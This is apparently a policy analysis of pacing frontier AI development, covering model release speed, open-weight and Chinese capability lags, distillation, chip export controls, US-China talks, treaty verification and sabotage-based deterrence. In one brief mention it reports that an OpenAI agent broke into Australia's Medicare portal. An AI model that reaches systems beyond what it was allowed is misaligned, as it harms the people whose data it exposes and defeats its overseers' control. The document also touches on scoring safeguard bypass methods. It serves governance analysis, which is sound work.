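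The department's main problem was that it had the power to act but no standard for when to use it. Officials and Anthropic could disagree about whether a weakness was serious because the industry had no common scale. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four questions: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would score low on the first question. The questions are sensible, but government experts should set the scores that justify an order.

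### New models every twelve weeks

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), 84 days after Fable 5. It has since released Fable 5.2. Official timetables look slow by comparison:

| Event | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce order after Fable 5's launch | 9 June | 12 June | 3 |
| Australia's announcement of the breach to its acceptance of the review | 24 September | 10 November | 47 |
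| Medicare breach to OpenAI's email | 19 June | 10 September | 83 |
| **Fable 5 to Fable 5.1** | **9 June** | **1 September** | **84** |
| Accord to its deadline for hiring auditors | 29 September | 31 December | 93 |
| Super Intelligence Force's period for settling policy | 15 October | 12 February | 120 |
| Accord to its deadline for minimum standards | 29 September | 31 January | 124 |

A government that waited for each model's release before studying it and writing rules for it would never catch up with new models. Australia heard about the Medicare breach after a delay almost exactly as long as the gap between one model and the next. The summaries California receives every three months will often describe a model its developer has already replaced, and Illinois's first audits are more than a year away.

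The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem. An upgrade from version 5 to 5.1 may change little that affects safety, and much of what officials learn about one model will apply to the next. Some developers are also slowing down. Anthropic, for example, postponed its next pre-training run.

A legislature can grant a regulator standing powers once, and officials can then use them whenever the conditions are met, without a new law for each model. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after one crashed in Ethiopia, and did not need Congress to debate the aircraft first. The Commerce Department also took three days, because it already had the export rules.

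The same example shows that a regulator with the power to act may not act in time. Another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and the American regulator left the type in service for more than four months afterwards. It could have grounded the planes at any point, but it did not conclude from the first crash that the danger justified doing so. AI regulators will face this problem more often, because an AI model has no record of accidents before its release and experts may disagree about what its test results mean.

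A standing power over AI would therefore work best if officials learned about a model before it was finished and had their own experts to test it. The law should define the danger that justifies an order, and keep the order in force while the developer appeals. Under a clearer law, officials might have asked Anthropic for a new classifier and left Fable online. If the first order were short and lapsed unless officials produced more evidence, mistakes would do less harm, so officials would have less reason to hesitate.

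The power would also have to cover training and internal use. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the start of December. The rewrite would help officials learn what happens inside a developer before release, but someone would still need the legal power to act on that information. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants Congress to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, but that power would cover only release.

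## How far behind are those who would ignore the rules?

A law restrains only the developers it can reach. Whether other developers make it pointless depends partly on how soon they could do the same things. Most measurements put their models four to seven months behind the leading ones, but these measurements compare different groups and different skills.

The broadest figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025. The test was lenient because Epoch allowed for uncertainty in the scores by recalculating them many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open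 model as level if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. When Epoch required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the leading model's, the gap grew to six months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures cyber skills separately. It reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models carry out long attacks on simulated networks without help, including one attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older on these attacks, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used only a few networks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the newer results suggested that open models were catching up.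 But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber, so the gap may not have narrowed further.

China looks closest to the United States in figures from Stanford University's AI Index. According to Fortune (2026), the index found that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 39 points, or 2.7%, on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* concludes that the gap "has effectively closed". The 2.7% figure means little because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so a 39-point lead means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the lead was over 300 points, which corresponds to at least 85%. Voters often ask questions that both models answer well, so Chinese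 models could nearly tie on Arena and still be many months behind on difficult work.

Amodei wrote in his November essay that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker. He sees unreleased models that outsiders do not, but his estimate is a judgement, not a measurement.

| Comparison | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed models, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Index of many benchmarks |
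| Open-weight behind closed models, cyber, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | Short tasks and simulated networks |
| Open-weight behind closed models, cyber, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | Cyber index |
| Chinese behind American models (Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk) | About 7 months | Dates of public release |
| Chinese behind American models, March 2026 (Stanford HAI) | 39 points, with no equivalent in months | Votes on pairs of answers |
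| Chinese behind American models, November 2026 (Amodei) | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | Personal estimate |

### From test scores to real use

The true lag is probably longer than the benchmarks suggest, partly because developers can tune a model to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Some of that difference may be spurious, because private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and a badly configured host can lower the scores.

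American companies also use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. The lag grows with the difficulty of the task. In tests by the British and American testing institutes, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but could not do the hardest work in exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

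For many purposes, though, a follower does not need the best model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for, whereas nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 for valuable work in early 2025. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

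Open models are also cheap to run and rarely refuse requests. A long test run cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's models, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly. A criminal may well prefer a six-month-old model that complies with requests to a newer one whose developer can close their account.

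An average lag is also a poor guide to when followers will acquire a particular dangerous ability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its lag estimate of four to seven months does not predict how soon open models will match them.

### How followers keep up

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride close behind another rider to save effort. The developers read published research and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. They can wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice tasks for much less money. They also train on the leading models' answers.

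The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation makes up about six and a half months of the American lead over China. Leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on past gains in capability from added compute, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, and distillation is worth two doublings. This is why 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The estimate relies heavily on a few experiments with DeepSeek's R1, so the true figure could be quite different.

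The copying is extensive. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, the most useful part for training a student model, and look for suspicious patterns of requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data collected by 90 to 99%, but it expects copiers to find ways around them. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

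Coding ability is especially hard to protect from copying. When a customer's computer carries out a model's instructions, the customer has to be able to see them. A copier can then test the code and train a model on what works, without seeing the reasoning behind it. In ChinaTalk's view, China has gained most from copying in this area, which is also the one most relevant to cyberattacks and to AI that builds its successors.

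If someone stole a model's weights, these averages would not apply, because the thief's lag for that model would fall to zero. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and would have to steal again or do original research to keep up with the next one.

### Chips and export controls

American export controls aim to keep the best AI chips away from Chinese developers, and they have been effective at limiting Chinese chip manufacturing. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines or enough fast memory. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cited a forecast that the Chinese company Huawei would supply only 4% as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

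The controls have worked less well at keeping Chinese companies from using American chips. 80,000 Hours expects those chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some legally, including more than a million graphics cards in 2026 that fell just under the legal limits. Smugglers supply others, and one network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Most of all, Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four engineers flew their training data from Beijing to Malaysia on hard drives packed in suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

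Enforcement can make a difference. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

But the United States has been inconsistent in restricting chips. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, partly because Beijing had told its companies to hold off, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. On 16 November, the department issued an interim rule on renting chips abroad, and nobody yet knows how well it works.

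The rule came during a scandal about Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major customer of Nvidia. Megaspeed faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. On 29 October, the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The newspaper also reported that Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November, the department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology.

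Members of both parties now want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal that Lau and colleagues describe, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, have supported including restrictions in the final bill. Meanwhile, Nvidia has said it will require some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

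### What a delay costs

Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead and a rule costs it *d* months of progress. A follower who works independently gains all of those months. One who partly copies the leader also slows down, and loses a share *s* of the delay. The remaining lead is

*L* − *d*(1 − *s*).

A three-month delay reduces a six-month lead to three months if *s* is 0, and to four and a half months if *s* is 0.5.

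Nobody has measured *s*, but IFP's estimate suggests a value. If compute alone would put China 13 months behind and copying halves the gap, China is six and a half months behind. If American developers then stopped for three months, the gap due to compute would shrink to ten months, and if copying still halved it, China would be five months behind. The lead would have fallen by one and a half months instead of three, so *s* is 0.5. It could be lower, because Chinese companies would keep what they had already learned and still have a few months of American work to catch up on.

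Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei as writing in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that do not slow down "will pull ahead". That is exactly right only if *s* is 0. Otherwise the leader can delay by up to *L*/(1 − *s*) without falling behind, which is twice the lead if *s* is 0.5. In that case, the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain would be just about possible with a lead of six to twelve months, but it would use up the entire lead.

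Blocking copying would therefore help less than one might expect. It would increase the American lead, but Chinese developers would no longer lose anything when American ones slowed down. On IFP's numbers, China would catch up 13 months into a total American halt whether or not copying was blocked. Blocking it would still keep China further behind until then. After a three-month halt, for example, China would be ten months behind instead of five.

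How much of its lead America would lose also depends on the kind of rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety legislation would add only 1 to 2% to the cost of training. That would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8, and on IFP's scale a 2% loss of compute shortens the lead by around three days. Requiring risk assessments and incident reports would therefore have little effect on the lead, even if China ignored such rules entirely. A cap that halved American developers' compute would shorten the lead by a little over three months, before counting any effect on copying.

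A rule that only delayed releases would shrink the American lead even less, because American companies would keep improving their models while Chinese ones had fewer new models to copy. According to ChinaTalk, this might widen the real gap. But the rule would do nothing about the dangers of internal use, where the July breach began.

### When one delay follows another

A leader could take one short delay and stay ahead under almost any of these assumptions. Waiting after every new model is a harder case. The figures below show the remaining lead in months if the leader starts six months ahead and loses three months of progress with each wait. A negative number means that the follower is ahead.

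| Number of waits | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 3 | −3 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 4 | −6 | 0 | 3 |

Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days, so a company could go through four delays in about a year. At that rate, even a follower that gains only half of each delay would catch up.

The waiting period Amodei proposes would reduce the lead by less than the table assumes. Lifland estimates that even if the wait of 60 to 90 days were permanent, it would delay the automation of white-collar work by only 3.5 to 5 months in total. A six-month lead would then shrink to 1 to 2.5 months if *s* is 0, or to about 3.5 to 4.25 months if *s* is 0.5. The leader could also regain ground after a delay ended, since it would still have far more chips. But if AI greatly speeds up its own development, whoever is slightly ahead when that happens could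 gain much more than these figures suggest.

A government that relied on repeated waits should therefore measure the lead regularly and decide in advance the smallest lead it would accept. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that anxiety about China leads people to count Chinese advantages that would matter little during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips it would need to build frontier models with the extra power.

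### States, companies and small groups

China is the only rival state whose progress has been measured well. It will probably match today's public American models within a year whatever the United States does. It would still be behind after an American slowdown of a few months, but not after an open-ended one. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a long pause by one country, but a weak one against testing, reporting or a short wait. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place while companies slow down, which is consistent with these estimates because more chips would let China progress without copying. A government with no frontier developer of its own is much further behind and depends on buying, copying or stealing what others make.

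Less careful companies are the closest followers. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on Arena, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Since they do their own research, a delay at one of them slows the others very little. If the leader is two months ahead and stops for six weeks, it has about two weeks of its lead left. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was holding back its next training run. So the premise that others will soon have the same capability is most accurate for companies. But one law can cover all the American companies, though not a foreign state. Developing a leading model now costs billions of dollars, and Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend that much.

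Criminals, terrorists and other small groups cannot spend nearly that much, so they mostly depend on what others publish or fail to secure. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a small group with enough hardware can use it the same day. Hardware also becomes less of an obstacle over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

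An American rule on training affects these groups only indirectly. Most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, so how quickly small groups gain new abilities depends largely on decisions in China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that slower American progress would give Chinese developers weaker models to copy or steal, which should delay what they publish. Better security at American companies would help more directly. Neither measure can take back a model already in circulation, so a limit can only keep small groups from abilities that no published or stolen model yet has.

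## Would rival states keep a shared limit?

The United States would lose much less of its lead by slowing down if China slowed down too. But one government might sign an agreement and then secretly break it. The temptation to cheat depends on how much a government thinks it could gain by racing, how dangerous it thinks racing is, and how likely the other side is to find out.

### Two games

People who expect cheating usually think of the prisoner's dilemma. Grace's arms race is an example, because each side does better by building, no matter what the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had built. The stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau, is more hopeful. Hunters must work together to catch a stag, but each can catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the stag, but will hunt it only if he trusts the others not to run off after a hare. Grace's game with a 50% chance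 of destruction works the same way.

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that an AI race can be either game. In its model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one with fewer precautions. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, gets a benefit *A*. The other gets a smaller benefit, *B*, from using it later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either speeds up, both lose *c* because of the added danger of misuse, war or losing control of the AI.

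Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%. If neither country races, each can expect 6, the average of 10 and 2. A country that races alone can expect 8 − *c* and leaves the other with 4 − *c*. If both race, each gets 6 − *c*. When racing adds only a little danger, with *c* at 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first:

| *c* = 1 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
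| United States races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gets the United States 7 instead of 6 if China holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if China races. China is in the same position, so both race and get 5. If *c* rises to 3, the payoffs change:

| *c* = 3 | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| United States races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

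Now a country that breaks the limit while the other keeps it gets 5 instead of 6, so neither has a reason to cheat. But if China races, the United States still does better by racing too. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs have the same order as in a stag hunt. The game changes this way when *c* exceeds the extra benefit a country can expect from racing alone, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 2 here.

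When the danger is greater, countries also need less trust in each other to keep a limit. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above 2/*c*. That threshold is 67% when *c* is 3 and 20% when *c* is 10.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same danger, but each government acts on its own estimate, and the American one appears to be low. Donald Trump recently called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A serious accident could change both governments' incentives, even if the technology stayed the same, by convincing them that racing was more dangerous than they had thought.

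In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. If one speeds up, the other can punish it by speeding up in every later round. This threat works best when many rounds remain and both countries earn more from ordinary AI if neither races. It loses its force once AGI could arrive in the next round. Governments may therefore find it hardest to cooperate just when they start to take the danger seriously, which is a reason to begin negotiating early.

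### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other about accidents and to keep people in charge of major military decisions. None of this limits how either country trains AI.

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House also said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue had already taken place during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), but the American administration called the November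 talks the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, gave the date of the next session as 27 November. It is unclear whether that session took place.

The incident channel would be useful only if both governments knew what was happening inside their own companies. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that each government would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on which incidents to share, and would probably need technical staff to handle them. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, and the channel would not have shortened that delay.

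The talks on testing may matter more in the long run. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If American and Chinese scientists measured danger in the same way, their governments could more easily agree on the size of *c*.

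Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA notes that the agreement was not in any written statement, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult because an outsider who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether a person or a program approved it.

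On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin. The announcement is still a change for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win. But the two countries continue to compete. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules two days before the summit, and Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

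China already regulates AI, but its rules mostly concern what the public sees. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on content and training data. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must file their algorithms with the internet regulator. Labelling rules for AI-generated content followed in September 2025. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so, like most American law, they do little to limit training or internal use. These rules show that the Chinese government can restrain its companies when it wants to, but they are not evidence that it would let foreigners check whether those companies comply.

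The two governments also disagree about who should make international rules. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role, while Trump rejects "any form of globalist regulation". An agreement between the two countries is therefore more likely in the near future than a global one.

### A treaty or a threat

A global treaty is what Nate Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute has in mind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would last until people could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Its main rules are:

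- Nobody may train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones do not.
- Owners must keep any group of more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or their equivalent in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Inspectors have constant physical access to the monitored chips, at least until engineers develop reliable monitoring devices that are built into them.
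- Governments forbid research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify.
- Members restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the coalition. They respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and can take further steps to disrupt a dangerous project.

The treaty would let people keep using current models but would severely limit new training. Training DeepSeek's R1, already an old model, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow.

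The ban on research is meant to stop better methods from weakening the limit, a problem Hooker warned about with compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in just over four years a run of 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today, and developers could do it without any monitoring. A single invention can also reduce the number suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it to about a seventh.

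The main objection is that neither government wants this treaty. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not exist and that the United States would have to give up its technological lead. A president who thinks AI is almost completely good will not accept a halt lasting decades. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, which is roughly what the present talks could become. Those steps between the two countries would not be enough, because they expect that another country would probably catch up within a couple of years if nobody enforced the limits elsewhere.

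States can deter each other without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that sees a rival's AI project as a threat to its security can sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack. Each state knows the other can do this, so neither gains much from an all-out race. The three compare this to mutual assured destruction, in which the threat of nuclear retaliation discourages a first strike, and say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

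*Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls deterrence promising but raises serious objections. Threats of sabotage could lead to military conflict, and they would probably slow AI down without stopping it permanently. If developers became good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

The last objection seems the most important, because developers have good reasons to improve their security. As RAND found, nobody can yet keep out the most capable state hackers, so the threat of sabotage is currently believable. The same weakness lets those hackers steal a model's weights. A company that fixed this weakness would protect its models from theft, but would also make its government's rivals more likely to consider missile strikes. By contrast, a treaty with inspectors would work just as well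 if every data centre were secure against hackers.

### What inspectors could see

Both designs require each government to know what the other is building. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking for tools that would make pacing possible. Amodei's September essay, which links to the letter, proposes coordination with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible", because their compliance would be hard to verify. Governments can develop such tools without deciding to slow down, and if they wait until they want an agreement, they may have no way to verify it.

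Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. In the first table, a country that secretly races while the other holds back gets 7, instead of the 6 it would get by holding back too. If the other finds out in time and races too, both get 5. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 50%. If being first were worth 20 instead of 10, inspectors would need a 78% chance of catching the cheat. So the more decisive each government thinks the first AGI would be, the more reliable verification has to be.

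Some kinds of AI development are much easier to check than others:

| What to check | How inspectors could check it | How easy it is to hide |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Count them at the few factories that make the most advanced ones | Hard |
| Chips already sold | Compare sales records with declarations and visits | Moderately hard, since smuggled chips may be missing from the records |
| Large data centres | Look at electricity use and satellite images, then visit | Hard |
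| Large training runs | Monitor the chips in known data centres | Hard in a known centre, much easier in a secret one |
| Small training runs | Rely on tips and inspections | Easy |
| Better algorithms | Interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use spies | Easy |

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second in training. A secret site with sixteen of them, the most the draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored, would take roughly a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The sixteen-chip limit is sensible for one small laboratory, but somebody could try to link many groups of sixteen together.

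A smuggling network can supply far more. The network that moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips to China could have bought about 5,000 H100s at the price Scher and colleagues give. These would use roughly seven megawatts, about as much as a large factory. A training run on them could pass the treaty's limit in little more than two days, so even a fairly small secret site could break the rule. But it would take more than seven months to reach 10²⁶ operations, which the largest known training runs had exceeded by 2025. To get well beyond today's models, a cheat would need many more chips, which are harder to hide, or much better algorithms.

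Algorithms are the weakest point, because a researcher can have a valuable idea without using any chips and write it down in a few pages. Scher and colleagues think verification is still possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments could interview them and reward anyone who reports a violation. Inspectors could also check that approved training runs used only known methods, since an unfamiliar one would suggest secret research. These measures would be intrusive and would work much better in a country where researchers can safely speak to foreigners. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an authoritarian government could abuse the tracking of researchers, but think superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom.

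### Do cheaters always win?

States that cheated on shared limits have sometimes won, but not always. Three past cases resemble different parts of AI.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best example of successful cheating. The Soviet Union helped create the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling these weapons, and then greatly expanded its own programme. Biopreparat, the ostensibly civilian organisation at its centre, was part of a system that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

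Abraham and colleagues mention the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of rivals restraining themselves because of a shared danger. That is true of the United States, which had given up its biological weapons before the treaty, but not of the Soviet Union, whose violations remained largely hidden for over 15 years. The convention has no inspectors, and any country that suspected a violation had to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

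But the Soviet Union gained little from its success. It could hardly use the weapons against a country with nuclear missiles, and they did not prevent its collapse. Secret AI research could be just as hard to distinguish from legitimate work, because a better training method can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory. The payoff could be far larger, however, if AI that improves itself gives the first country to build it a lasting advantage. An AI research ban without inspections would therefore be even riskier than the convention was.

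Nuclear inspections have a better record. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Inspectors can measure this material, and they know that a bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium. In 1963, John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. More than sixty years later, only nine are thought to have them. Treaties and inspections are only part of the reason, since many countries also rely on American protection.

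Inspectors have missed things too. Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. Its extent became clear only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, and the agency then gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. By contrast, inspectors did find in 1992 that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration, but other governments could not agree on a response that worked, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

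Advanced chips resemble nuclear material in that few places can make them and inspectors can count them. But chips are much more common, millions of them do ordinary commercial work, and counting them doesn't show what they are calculating. The computing needed for a given AI capability has also fallen by two-thirds each year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. The greatest difference is how long governments have to respond. They may have years after catching a nuclear cheat, but the smuggled chips in the example above could pass the training limit in days. Members of an AI treaty would therefore need to agree on their response in advance.

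The people who ignored American encryption controls gained an advantage most easily. In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export software only with weak keys, often 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez tried enough of them to read a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

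Meanwhile, anyone abroad could get stronger encryption. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP had spread over the internet since 1991, and its supporters later printed the source code as a book, which they could legally export and scan into a computer overseas. Foreign companies sold strong encryption to customers whom American companies had to turn away. The US government dropped most of its export controls on encryption in 2000.

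Critics of AI limits are right to cite this case when the limit concerns something people can copy, such as published weights or a known algorithm. It is a poor guide to frontier training, because 100,000 chips cannot be copied and distributed like printed code. The encryption controls also had little support from other countries whose companies could write the same software. A treaty on training would have the same weakness if its members could still publish the weights of their strongest models, since any government outside the treaty could download them and continue from there.
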